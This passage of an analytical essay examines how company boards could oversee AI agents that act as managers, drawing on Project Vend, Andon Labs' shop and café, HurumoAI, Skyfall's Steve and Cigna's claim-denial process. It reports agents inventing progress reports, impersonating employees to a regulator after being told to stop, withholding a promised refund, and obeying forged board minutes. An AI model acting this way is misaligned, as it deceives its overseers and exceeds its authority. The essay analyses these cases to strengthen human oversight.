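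Boeing's directors had the formal power to dismiss Muilenburg at any time between the two crashes, and they used it later in 2019. But directors who hear of danger only when management chooses to tell them have no oversight system, because they learn least when management is mistaken or has something to hide. Boeing's managers may have sincerely believed that the plane was safe, and a board needs a way to find out when such a belief is wrong.

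### Whether an agent's dashboard would be enough

Suppose the car-seat company's agent gives the directors a live dashboard of output, sales, complaints and injuries. They would appear much better informed than Boeing's board was. A court would probably not find that they had utterly failed to set up a reporting system, particularly if they discussed the dashboard at every meeting.

Courts have accepted weaker arrangements than that. In 2020 the software company SolarWinds disclosed that hackers had used its product to break into its customers' networks, including those of American government departments. Its board had assigned cybersecurity to two committees, but apparently neither reported to the full board on the subject in the two years before the disclosure. In 2022 the Court of Chancery called the reporting subpar but dismissed the shareholders' claim, because a poor system is not evidence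 of bad faith.

Mojica imagines that Caremark's directors had used an AI system to detect illegal payments, and that it flagged only 40% of them. She thinks the directors might still escape liability, since they had a system. If it also flagged 5% of honest payments, its J, the measure introduced earlier for board votes, would be 0.35. The legal test is whether directors tried to stay informed, so passing it does not prove that their control is real.

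The dashboard would repeat a serious weakness in Boeing's oversight, because the directors would still hear about danger only when management recognised it. The agent would decide which complaints count as injuries, which injuries to blame on the seat, and when a green light turns red. If it classed a broken buckle as misuse by a parent, the directors would see a green light. Receiving figures every second instead of every month would not fix this. A dashboard would come closer to what the court expected in *Marchand* if the directors chose what it must show and received some information, such as reports from hospitals or safety regulators, without it passing through the agent.

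Replacing a human chief executive also removes someone with a legal duty to speak up. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, the Court of Chancery held that officers, like directors, owe a duty of oversight, which includes reporting warning signs to their superiors or the board. Software has no legal duties, so the car-seat company would need at least one person whose job is to bring bad news to the directors.

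Lawyers have begun to apply the duty of oversight to AI. *Does AI Care About Caremark?* (2026), by the American law firm Akin, argues that a board needs a view of AI risk across the whole company because scattered controls in individual departments are not enough. Rules for audit committees set out roughly what is expected of directors, but Akin finds no equivalent baseline for AI. The firm suggests writing AI oversight into a committee's charter, which would correct one of Boeing's omissions. It also warns that even well-governed companies may lack the minimum reporting system. That may be true, but after SolarWinds a court seems unlikely to hold such a company's directors liable unless they had made no effort at all.

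California defines human involvement more strictly, though for a different purpose. Its privacy regulator has rules for software that replaces human decisions about consumers. According to Akin's summary, a company may fall outside these rules if a human reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it independently along with other information, and has authority to change the decision. Directors who only watched the agent's dashboard would meet just the last condition, authority to change the decision.

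### Britain and Germany

In British law, section 173 of the Companies Act 2006 requires each director to exercise independent judgment. Directors may still take advice, delegate work, and follow a contract that the company has properly made, even if it restricts their later choices. But a director who approves whatever an agent recommends without forming a view would seem to breach the duty, however good the recommendations are.

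Möslein used the Barings case for the principle that directors must supervise what they delegate. The case also shows why they should care who writes the reports. Nick Leeson, a trader in Singapore, lost £827 million and brought down the bank in 1995. He ran both the trading and the office that recorded and settled the trades, so he could hide his losses from London. Internal auditors had recommended separating the two jobs in 1994, but the bank had not done it. An English court later disqualified three of the bank's former directors from running companies. An agent manager that both makes decisions and prepares the board's figures would combine the roles in the same way.

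Germany comes closest to forbidding the car-seat company's plan. Under section 76 of its Stock Corporation Act, the management board must lead the company on its own responsibility, and its members must be natural persons. Lawyers generally take this to mean the board can delegate the preparation and execution of leading decisions, but not the decisions. An agent could therefore do much of a German chief executive's work, but people would still have to decide the company's strategy.

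German law also leaves less of the reporting to management's discretion. The management board must set up a system to detect threats to the company's survival early, and it must report to the supervisory board on specified subjects at fixed intervals. The supervisory board can demand further reports at any time and inspect the books itself or hire an expert to inspect them. In 2021, after the payments company Wirecard collapsed in an accounting scandal, Germany gave members of a listed company's audit committee the right to question, through the committee's chair, the heads of departments such as internal audit directly rather than through management. At a company run by an agent manager, this right would be of little use unless those departments still had human heads, or were at least run by systems the agent did not control.

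## AI managers in small businesses: Project Vend, HurumoAI and Skyfall

Since 2025, several companies have put AI agents in charge of real shops, a café and small software businesses. The people who set up each trial took the place of a board. They gave the agent its goal, limited its spending and stepped in when something went wrong. Their job was easier than that of a large company's directors, because a few engineers can follow almost everything that happens in a small shop. An agent that misled them would probably have misled a part-time board too.

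### A shop in Anthropic's office

The best-documented trial began in early 2025 at the San Francisco office of Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how the company and Andon Labs, a firm that evaluates AI systems, let a version of Claude run a small shop for about a month. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. The agent, called Claudius, was told to make a profit and avoid bankruptcy. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack, a workplace messaging service. Andon Labs' staff restocked the shop. They also acted as its wholesaler, without telling Claudius that they were doing so.

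Claudius lost money. It was good at finding suppliers, and it refused requests for dangerous goods. But when a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15, it only promised to keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than they cost because it quoted prices without looking them up. It also gave Anthropic's employees a 25% discount, although one of them pointed out that they made up 99% of its customers. Claudius then announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. A board that read only the announcement would have thought the problem was solved.

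Claudius invented some of what it reported. For a time it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. It described a conversation about restocking with "Sarah" at Andon Labs, where no such person worked, and claimed it would deliver products in person wearing a blue blazer. Its internal notes then recorded a meeting with Anthropic's security team that never took place, and an activity log that relied on those notes would have included it. Andon Labs' staff knew at once that no Sarah worked there, but a director of a company with 50,000 employees would have had to check.

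### An AI chief executive that mostly agreed

For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models and gave Claudius better tools, including customer records and a display of what each item had cost. Claudius still could not make payments itself, so it had to check with a person before every purchase. It also reported to an AI chief executive called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and ruled that all financial decisions needed its approval.

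According to Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025), discounts then fell by about 80% and Claudius gave away half as many items. Cash refused more than a hundred requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. These increases are better evidence of rubber-stamping than the approval rate alone, which could reflect customers who deserved leniency. Refunds and store credits also cost a shop the whole sale, rather than part of the price as a discount does. Anthropic concluded that the business may have started making money in spite of its chief executive.

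Cash and Claudius ran on the same underlying model, and Anthropic thinks they shared many of the same blind spots. They sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". Cash's reports were not always reliable. One gave a quarterly revenue target of $15,000, revenue so far of $2,649.20 and a remaining gap of $12,287.25, but the gap should have been $12,350.80. The $63.55 error is small, but directors would want to know that their chief executive's figures did not add up, and they could find this out by redoing the subtraction.

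Procedures helped more than the chief executive did. Anthropic made Claudius use its research tools to check prices and delivery times before responding to requests for new products. Claudius then quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, but both were more realistic, and weekly losses became rare. Anthropic made several other changes during the same period, and its employees grew tired of haggling, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the procedures.

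This finding should carry over to large companies better than most of the others. A rule requiring a cost check before every quote takes no more of a director's time for ten million quotes than for ten. Such rules work best for routine decisions where somebody already knows what a careful person would check, and a board could not write a similar checklist for buying a competitor.

Procedures also don't cover dangers that nobody has anticipated. An employee asked Claudius to fix a price in advance for onions in January, and both agents were ready to sign until another employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. The shop was lucky that a customer knew the law, but a company whose agents sign thousands of contracts a day can't rely on customers to spot the illegal ones.

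### Forged orders from the board

Anthropic also let reporters at *The Wall Street Journal* test both versions of the system in their newsroom. The reporters quickly manipulated the agent, according to Retail Customer Experience's *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026). Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that they got it to give away all its stock and go bankrupt.

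Journal columnist Joanna Stern reported in December 2025 that adding Seymour Cash restored some order until a reporter produced forged company papers. They included minutes of a purported board meeting that suspended the chief executive's power to approve decisions. The two agents discussed the papers and accepted them, and everything in the machine became free again.

Something similar had happened in Anthropic's office without forged papers. During a vote on a name for the new AI chief executive, an employee claimed, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for a suggestion by a colleague, Mihir. Claudius accepted the claim, mistakenly treated the vote as an election for the job, and announced that Mihir had won. The people running the trial had to take back control.

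These were pranks, but they expose a weakness in any board's right to override an agent manager. The directors can dismiss the agent only if it, or the software around it, can tell their order from a forgery. A human chief executive knows the directors personally and can telephone the chair. Even people can be fooled. In 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video call with fake versions of his colleagues. An agent that knows the board only through text has far fewer ways to check who sent an order.

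Suppose a board sends its agent manager 12 genuine orders a year, while customers, employees and fraudsters send it 1,200 messages that falsely claim the board's authority. These figures are invented. J, used earlier to rate board votes, is here the share of genuine orders the agent obeys minus the share of false orders it obeys.

| How the agent treats an order from "the board" | Genuine orders obeyed (of 12) | False orders obeyed (of 1,200) | J |
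|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys every order | 12 | 1,200 | 0.00 |
| Refuses every order | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Judges whether the message is convincing | 11 | 24 | 0.90 |
| Checks for a valid signature | 11 | 0 | 0.92 |

The agent that judges each message correctly identifies 98% of the false ones, and its J is nearly as high as that of the agent that checks signatures. Yet 24 of the 35 orders it obeys are false, because false orders are far more common than genuine ones. Training the agent to be more suspicious would help, but it might then refuse more of the board's real orders, which would take away the board's control just as obeying forgeries does.

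A digital signature avoids most of this trade-off. Each director holds a secret key, and software can check that the holder of that key approved a message and that nobody has altered it since. The payment or pricing system should run this check, because someone might persuade the AI model to skip it. With this check in place, the Journal's reporters could not have changed a price even after convincing both agents.

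A signature shows which key approved an order, but not whether the order is valid. To check validity, the system also needs the board's rules, such as how many directors must sign, and a number on each order so that nobody can reuse an old one. Management must not issue the keys, or an agent could lock the directors out. A board might let any one director pause the agent but require a majority to release money, since an unnecessary pause usually does less harm than a fraudulent payment.

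### A store in San Francisco

Andon Labs next gave an agent a shop to run. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that in 2026 the company signed a three-year lease in San Francisco at $7,500 a month and gave the agent, Luna, $100,000 and a company credit card. Luna, which runs on Claude, chose the products and hired two people to work in the store, Andon Market. The founders said they wanted to learn how much autonomy an AI can responsibly hold, not to build a chain. Rent comes to $270,000 over the three years, so without sales Luna's budget would have covered about 13 months of it.

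Andon Labs formally employs the workers and guarantees their pay, according to Fortune (2026), although Lukas Petersson, one of the founders, speaks of zero human "decision-makers". Its human staff also deal with personnel matters such as paying workers when Luna cancels a shift, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Luna told Sherwood News that it owned and operated the store, was in effect its chief executive, and had a "board of advisers" at Andon Labs. Luna cannot own a store, and Andon Labs is much more than an adviser because it holds the lease and employs the staff. Directors should not rely on an agent to tell customers or suppliers how much authority it has.

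In its early weeks the store lost about $13,000. Luna calculated that the store needed to earn about $500 a day to break even, and a director could check that figure without knowing anything about AI. The rent is about $247 a day, and two full-time employees at an assumed $20 an hour would cost another $229, leaving $24 for everything else, including the goods. So the estimate is plausible if it means $500 after paying suppliers, but far too low if it means $500 in sales. According to a September headline that Slashdot relayed from a local reporter's visit, the store had no customers and was losing money fast.

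In August, Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna had written the attendance policy but forgotten it, so somebody had to remind it of the rules first. Most human managers would also have found grounds for dismissal in that record. The forgetting would matter more at a large employer, where an agent that remembered the policy for some workers but not others could expose the company to discrimination claims. A board could reduce that risk by keeping policies in a system that applies them automatically, instead of relying on the agent's memory.

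### The café in Stockholm

Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm in mid-April 2026 with an agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini model. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports revenue of 44,000 kronor, about $4,660, in the first two weeks. Mona had identified which permits the café needed and hired two baristas. It also charged a customer $952 for 300 free-coffee vouchers to hand out, and a startup $317 to have a pastry named after it. If both payments fell within those two weeks, they made up more than a quarter of the revenue.

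Mona was worse at ordering. It missed its main wholesaler's deadlines five times and had to pay for emergency deliveries. Willison (2026) reports in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* that it ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove, then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, until the staff explained that the eggs would probably explode. It also bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones. The baristas put its strangest purchases on a shelf that customers could see and called it the Hall of Shame.

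Mona also wrote to the city's alcohol licensing office in the name of an Andon Labs employee, reasoning that officials would answer a person faster. After being told to stop, it did so again under another employee's name. Mona may have lost track of the order or read it too narrowly, but it broke the order while its supervisors were paying close attention. A large company whose agent did this could be accused of deceiving a regulator. Its directors would do better to remove the agent's ability to send messages under employees' names than to tell it not to.

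By early May the café had made more than $5,700 in sales but had less than $5,000 of its original budget left, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026). The boom had ended by November, when Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, found that most days brought fewer than ten purchases. On many days the fees for running the AI model matched or exceeded the café's revenue.

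Those fees are weak evidence about large companies. Ten purchases at an assumed $6 each would bring in $60 a day, which would not pay a human manager either, and a business with thousands of customers would spread the cost of its AI over many more sales. The lack of profit also does not prove that Mona manages badly, because new cafés often struggle and Andon Labs did not run a second one with a human manager for comparison. Mona's unauthorised letters are a more useful warning to a large company, because the harm they could do does not depend on the café's sales.

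### HurumoAI's progress reports

The American journalist Evan Ratliff founded HurumoAI in 2025. It made software and nearly all its staff were AI agents, so he had less to look at than people at Andon Labs' businesses, who could look at the shelves. The agents included a chief executive and a chief technology officer, and could write emails, use Slack and make phone calls. Their product was a web app that would waste time on the internet for the user and send back a summary. Ratliff described the company in a November 2025 *Wired* article, *All of My Employees Are AI Agents, and So Are My Executives*.

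The technology chief, an agent called Ash Roy, phoned Ratliff and falsely reported that user testing had finished and that the app's performance on mobile phones was up 40%. The AI chief executive likewise claimed to have raised a seven-figure sum from investors. These fabrications persisted because the system saved the agents' statements to their memory files, and the agents could later repeat them as established fact.

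Ratliff was in the position of a board that learns about the company only from its management. Boeing's directors also heard what their managers chose to tell them, but those managers were describing real aircraft. Ash Roy's report was specific and sounded like a normal update, so reading it more carefully would not have exposed it. Ratliff could tell it was false because he knew the company had no testers.

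A director of a larger company would need evidence from somewhere else. Real user testing leaves traces such as recorded sessions and invoices, and a real investment appears in the company's bank account. Auditors already ask banks to confirm balances directly instead of accepting management's copy of a statement, and directors could require similar outside confirmation of any important claim an agent makes. This is easy for a bank balance but much harder for a claim such as "customers are happier", which no outsider can confirm.

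HurumoAI eventually produced a working app, with human help. It was one journalist's company, built with 2025 tools and written up to entertain as well as inform, so it does not show how often agents report false progress.

To measure deception, OpenAI gave its models coding tasks they could not complete because of an obstacle such as missing network access. According to the system card for GPT-5 (August 2025), which reports the model's test results, an older model, o3, was deceptive about its work in about 47% of cases, and GPT-5 in about 17%. If a company gave its agents 1,000 tasks a month and 50 of them were impossible, then at GPT-5's rate the board would receive eight or nine false reports of success among 950 that might well be true. OpenAI designed these tests to invite deception, so the rate in ordinary work should be lower.

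Guo and colleagues tested 11 models in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) on 200 tasks in which, for instance, a tool was broken or a needed source was missing. The agents commonly guessed the result, used another source without mentioning it or made up a file. Telling the agents not to do this brought only limited improvement, so a board that tells its agents to be honest will still need to check their reports.

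More capable agents may also mislead people to serve a goal. In February 2026, Andon Labs reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had made more money than any earlier model on Vending-Bench, a test in which a model manages a simulated vending business. During the test, it promised a customer a refund and then decided not to pay because every dollar counted. In a large company, a board that looked only at profit would have preferred this model to Claudius, which had been too generous to its customers.

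### What Skyfall's Steve may decide

In July 2026 the startup Skyfall AI announced that it would buy a small software business and make it the first fully autonomous company. According to *This Startup Wants to Buy a Company* (Gil, 2026), Skyfall planned to spend up to $1 million and double the business's revenue within six months, while an AI gradually took over pricing, marketing, customer support and finance. Skyfall's founders had practised on a simulated amusement park, where human players did several times better than the leading AI agents.

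On 9 November, Skyfall launched Steve, a network of agents that it calls the world's first AI chief executive, although another AI agent, Seymour Cash, had been given the title of chief executive a year earlier. Steve now runs three small online businesses that Skyfall bought. It plans work and assigns tasks to specialised agents. It also uses a computer model of the business to forecast the effect of a decision, then compares the forecast with the result. It can rewrite its own code and instructions.

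The human owner keeps control of the goals and permissions and makes the most important decisions. Before Steve acts, a "policy engine" checks the proposed action against a list of rules based on the type of decision, the spending and the effect on customers. It then allows the action, allows it and notifies the owner, asks for the owner's approval, or blocks it. In Skyfall's example, Steve could issue refunds of up to $30 by itself but would have to ask about larger ones.

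This is close to the reserved powers of a board, and it lets a person concentrate on a few large decisions. But a limit on each decision does not limit the total. A business with 5,000 customers could refund each one $30, or $150,000 in total, without asking anyone. The sum could be far greater at a large company, so a board would also want a daily or monthly limit. The engine also depends on a correct description of each action. If one of Steve's own agents could label a refund as a marketing expense, for instance, the refund limit might never apply.

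Skyfall adds that some of the engine's rules are "learnt over time" rather than set by the owner. It says that the owner's rules govern Steve's changes to itself, but does not explain in its launch announcement who approves a learned rule. This matters because Steve has already changed how it settles disputes. During a website update, a growth agent and an engineering agent kept passing the same task back and forth, and one of them lacked the access to complete it. Steve then gave a coordinating agent the power to settle such conflicts. The change was sensible, but the same change in a large company would move authority from one part of management to another, and directors would want to hear about it from someone other than management.

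Skyfall's technology chief, Kaheer Suleman, is more cautious than the company's publicity. *Köper hela företaget*, a Swedish article in Dagens PS on the July plan, quotes him as saying that people should always remain responsible to some extent. The same article gives an example of why it can help to have people close to the work. Amazon tested a system that moved warehouse workers between tasks every three minutes, and several managers asked engineers to turn it off because it ignored differences between workers. Amazon replied that only a few managers had complained, early in the test. Skyfall was looking for businesses with few workers, who would reportedly receive a departure package. A company run on its model might therefore have nobody left to make such a complaint.

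The early results are mixed. *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports, using figures that Skyfall supplied, that one business increased its monthly revenue by 127.7%, another is still 3% below its level at purchase, and the third had been on the system for only a week. Skyfall AI's announcement says that the second business has "stabilized" after five years of decline, but doesn't mention the 3%. Both descriptions can be true, but directors who received only the announcement would not learn about the shortfall.

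Even the 127.7% is hard to interpret without knowing the starting point. It could mean growth from $2,000 a month to about $4,550, or from $200,000 to about $455,000. It also doesn't measure profit, and Skyfall may have spent heavily on advertising. The company measured the growth over the last quarter but says only that Steve had run the business for "over two months", so some of the growth may have come before Steve took over.

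Neither the announcement nor Stanciuc's article cites an independent audit of these figures. Skyfall promised public dashboards showing each business's goals, decisions and results, but with the business under an invented name. Outsiders could check whether Skyfall's account was consistent, but could not confirm it with the business's customers or bank. A buyer of one of these businesses would want bank statements from before and after the earlier purchase, the advertising bills, and a list of the decisions a person had made or corrected.

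## Cigna's claim denials: how human approval became a formality

Skyfall's policy engine sends an AI manager's larger decisions to the owner for approval. This protects the business only if the owner reads them, and people who approve a machine's proposals all day may stop reading. In a well-documented example, doctors at Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, reportedly signed hundreds of thousands of claim denials that software had prepared. The software was much simpler than an AI agent, and the doctors were employees rather than directors, but the law relied on their judgement much as company law relies on a board's.

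### 1.2 seconds a claim

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described a Cigna system called PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis. Cigna had listed the tests and treatments it would pay for with each diagnosis. If a claim did not match the list, the software marked it for denial. A company doctor, known as a medical director, then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

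At that speed, 300,000 claims take 100 hours. One doctor, Cheryl Dopke, denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of the year, which would have taken her about 40 hours. Two colleagues denied more than 80,000 and 63,000, so three people apparently signed most of the denials. A former Cigna doctor described an even faster pace of 50 claims in 10 seconds. Neither speed leaves time to read a claim. At five minutes each, the 300,000 claims would have taken 25,000 hours, or two months' work for about 83 doctors.

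One of the claims Dopke denied was for a $350 blood test for Nick van Terheyden, who is himself a doctor. The test had confirmed that he lacked vitamin D. When he appealed, another Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden had no previously documented deficiency, although documenting one would normally have required a test. An outside reviewer ruled in his favour seven months after the test.

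A single wrong denial is weak evidence about the system. But doctors who don't open the files cannot tell a wrong denial from a right one, so the J of their signatures would be close to zero and their control would be nominal.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews happen after treatment and so do not deny anyone care. It also denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them, but it did not answer detailed questions about the numbers. A spokesperson later told Becker's that the press had "grossly mischaracterized" a simple tool (*Cigna sued following ProPublica report on unreviewed batches of denied claims*).

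Alan Muney, the former pediatrician whose team built the system, gave a better defence, which was that PxDx only helped Cigna find claims it already had a right to deny. If the list were perfect, having a doctor read every file would only add expense, but no list can anticipate every patient. Two former Cigna doctors also complained that the claims sent for denial lacked basic information such as the patient's gender.

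### How the signature lost its meaning

Cigna's PxDx process arose from the cost of denying claims. Normally a nurse screened a doubtful claim and a medical director reviewed it, and processing a denial could cost a few hundred dollars. Paying a small claim was cheaper than denying it, until PxDx cut the cost of denials enough to make them worthwhile.

In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. Its officials estimated this would add more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. A full review would probably have cost more than that, so the plan saved money only if the doctors skipped it.

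Cigna could deny claims so easily that nobody could read them all. It also sent its doctors a monthly scorecard showing how many PxDx cases they had handled. ProPublica does not report that their pay depended on this number, but people tend to try to keep a number up when their employer sends it to them every month. Debby Day, a former Cigna medical director, told reporters in 2024 that the company had threatened to fire her for working too slowly. Her account concerned ordinary case reviews, where doctors were supposed to open the file, unlike in PxDx.

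Doctors faced almost no consequences for agreeing with the software. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx denial. According to Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023), about 80% of the denials that Cigna's customers appealed were overturned. At those rates, 1,000 denials would lead to 50 appeals and 40 reversals, and nobody would look again at the other 950. The true error rate could be well below 80%, because patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal. But a doctor who signed a wrong denial would seldom hear about it, and Cigna kept the money unless the patient appealed.

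Disagreeing meant opening the file, spending several minutes on it and falling behind. At naviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth, the penalty was more explicit. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, from the newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered, describes a 2023 target for staff to keep patients' stays in rehabilitation within 1% of the length an algorithm had predicted. Staff who missed the target risked discipline. UnitedHealth has said that the algorithm does not make coverage decisions, but a target that tight would leave staff little room to depart from its predictions.

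The signature also appeared to satisfy the law. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer denies it on medical grounds, and each electronic signature recorded that a doctor had done so. A former executive said some of his colleagues thought the system might fall into a legal grey zone, but Cigna's lawyers approved it.

People at Cigna still controlled which claims it denied, but that control had moved from the doctors who signed the denials to the executives who decided what went on the list. The officials who considered the nerve test weighed the savings against what they called a "negative customer experience" before deciding.

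### Whether pushing a button counts as a decision

Patients sued Cigna in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California in July 2023. Their employers' health plans promised that a medical director would decide whether treatment was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because medical directors operated the system. Judge Dale Drozd rejected that argument in the court's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He held that the plan's plain language ruled out letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

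California law also allows only a licensed health professional to deny care as medically unnecessary. Drozd reasoned that if doctors spent 1.2 seconds on a request, as the patients alleged, they could not have overseen the algorithm, let alone made the decision themselves.

The ruling was a partial victory for the patients at an early stage, when the judge had to assume that their allegations were true. He dismissed their claims for unpaid benefits because they had not shown which terms of their plans covered the treatment. The patients also did not rebut Cigna's evidence that the insurance claims of three of the six plaintiffs had never gone through PxDx.

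In its answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied the 1.2-second allegation and denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". It admitted using PxDx for high-volume, low-cost treatments and to determine whether some services were medically necessary. By August 2026 it had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), which also mentions a similar lawsuit in Connecticut. Hoff (2026), in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*, reports that on 30 October the patients asked the court to let them represent 3 million people. No court has yet decided whether the figures are right, and the trial is scheduled for November 2027.

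California's insurance department coordinated an investigation with other states in 2023. Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that doctors who were "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output would struggle to comply with state law. None of these regulators appears to have announced a penalty over PxDx.

Maine fined Cigna $110,000 in April 2026 for unrelated failures in handling appeals and requests for approval before treatment. In the Maine Bureau of Insurance's *Consent Agreement and Order*, Cigna accepted that in 17 of 67 sampled first appeals about medical decisions, the reviewer was not the clinical peer that state rules required. Appeals are supposed to catch the first reviewer's mistakes, but they too can become a formality if the insurer assigns someone without the right expertise.

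### Why attention fades

Cigna gained when its doctors worked quickly, but experiments show that people miss a machine's errors even when no employer gains from speed. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had made some of the suggestions wrong on purpose.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
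|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

This is automation bias. Expertise reduced it, but even the most experienced radiologists misread more than half of the images when the suggestion was wrong. Directors who supervise an agent manager would often be closer to the inexperienced group.

Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, then a researcher at Columbia University, tested whether better AI makes people less careful. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, he had 181 professional recruiters assess 44 job applications each. He randomly gave some of them recommendations from an AI system that was right about 85% of the time, and others recommendations from one that was right about 75% of the time. The recruiters with the better system spent less time on each application and followed its recommendations more automatically. Their assessments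 were less accurate than those of recruiters with the worse system.

A simple calculation shows why a sensible person might behave this way. Reading a proposal is worthwhile when:

error rate × chance of catching the error × cost of the error > cost of reading

Suppose that reading a claim costs $10 of a reviewer's time, a careful reader catches 80% of errors, and each error costs $350. If the software is wrong 10% of the time, reading a claim saves $28 on average, well above the $10 it costs. If the software is wrong 2% of the time, reading saves only $5.60, less than it costs. A reviewer who then stops reading is making a reasonable choice about small claims, but will also miss the occasional error that costs far more than $350.

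Dell'Acqua's recruiters did worse because they relaxed, so they had apparently relaxed too much. His result means that directors can't assume their scrutiny will stay the same when the agent improves. A board need not choose a worse agent for this reason, but a company that switches to a better one should check how carefully people read its output afterwards.

At Cigna, a wrong denial saved the company money instead of costing it $350, unless the patient appealed. Reading claims more carefully would therefore have reduced Cigna's profit, even if the software had made many mistakes.

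### When overruling the machine makes things worse

In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li found reason to doubt that a manager who often overrules software is in control. They studied 15 companies that had introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire whomever they liked. Employees hired after the test was introduced stayed about 15% longer.

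The economists then looked at how often managers hired a lower-rated applicant when a higher-rated one was available. Managers who overruled the test more often tended to make hires who left sooner. If they had been using their own knowledge to correct the test, their hires should have stayed at least as long as other managers' hires. Many of the exceptions seem to have reflected bias or bad judgement.

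The study mainly measured how long people stayed in the job, which matters a great deal in a call centre but is less useful for judging a finance chief. The test was also designed for a common kind of job, and a board considering an unusual merger has no comparable test to rely on. Within those limits, the finding is strong evidence against judging supervisors by how often they say no.

Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approve 93% of the agent's requests for permission. This suggests that human approval of AI agents can also become a formality, though most of the requests may deserve approval. Unlike Cigna's doctors, these users bear the consequences of a bad approval, such as broken software.

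Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent work without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn is the work the agent does before it hands back to the user.

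Anthropic infers that experienced users stop approving each step and watch the work, stepping in when something goes wrong. This may well be the better way to supervise an agent. But an agent that does not stop for approval may do more in each turn, giving users more occasions to interrupt it. A higher rate of interruptions therefore does not prove that users are paying closer attention, or show how many serious mistakes they let through.

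Directors could copy part of this approach by approving fewer individual decisions and watching for problems. But a programmer can watch the agent work and test its code within minutes, while a director may see the business seven times a year.

### Laws that require a human

Governments have often responded to worries about automated decisions by requiring a person to take part. Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, reviewed 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Some banned decisions made solely by a machine, some stressed that officials were free to disagree with it, and others required human involvement to be meaningful. Green concluded that people mostly cannot do the checking these policies expect. He also argued that the policies make matters worse by making faulty systems look safe and letting agencies blame the person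 overseeing the system.

Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm before adopting it, and to show evidence that its proposed human oversight works. At Cigna, that would have meant testing whether doctors who signed denials in batches could catch the wrong ones. A company could run the same test on the people overseeing an agent manager by planting bad proposals among the real ones.

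Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, not merely to involve a human. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article names.

Naming automation bias is useful, but knowing about it does little to prevent it. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, who reviewed decades of research on automation in 2010, concluded that neither training nor instructions reliably prevent the bias. A Cigna doctor who knew about it would still have had 121,000 claims to sign. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to give overseers the necessary training, authority and support, which arguably includes time to read.

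Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to take effect in August 2026, but lawmakers have postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026, *Regulating AI Agents*). The earlier date covers uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and the later one covers AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

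Many agent managers may fall partly or wholly outside the article even then. Gardhouse and colleagues note that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. An agent that hires, dismisses or monitors workers would probably qualify as high-risk, while one that only buys stock and sets prices for a shop might not. They also find the Act's approach to oversight ill-suited to agents, which companies deploy so that people do not have to follow every step. Even PxDx might not be covered, since the Act does not treat software that only follows human-written rules as AI.

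### A doctor's signature and a director's vote

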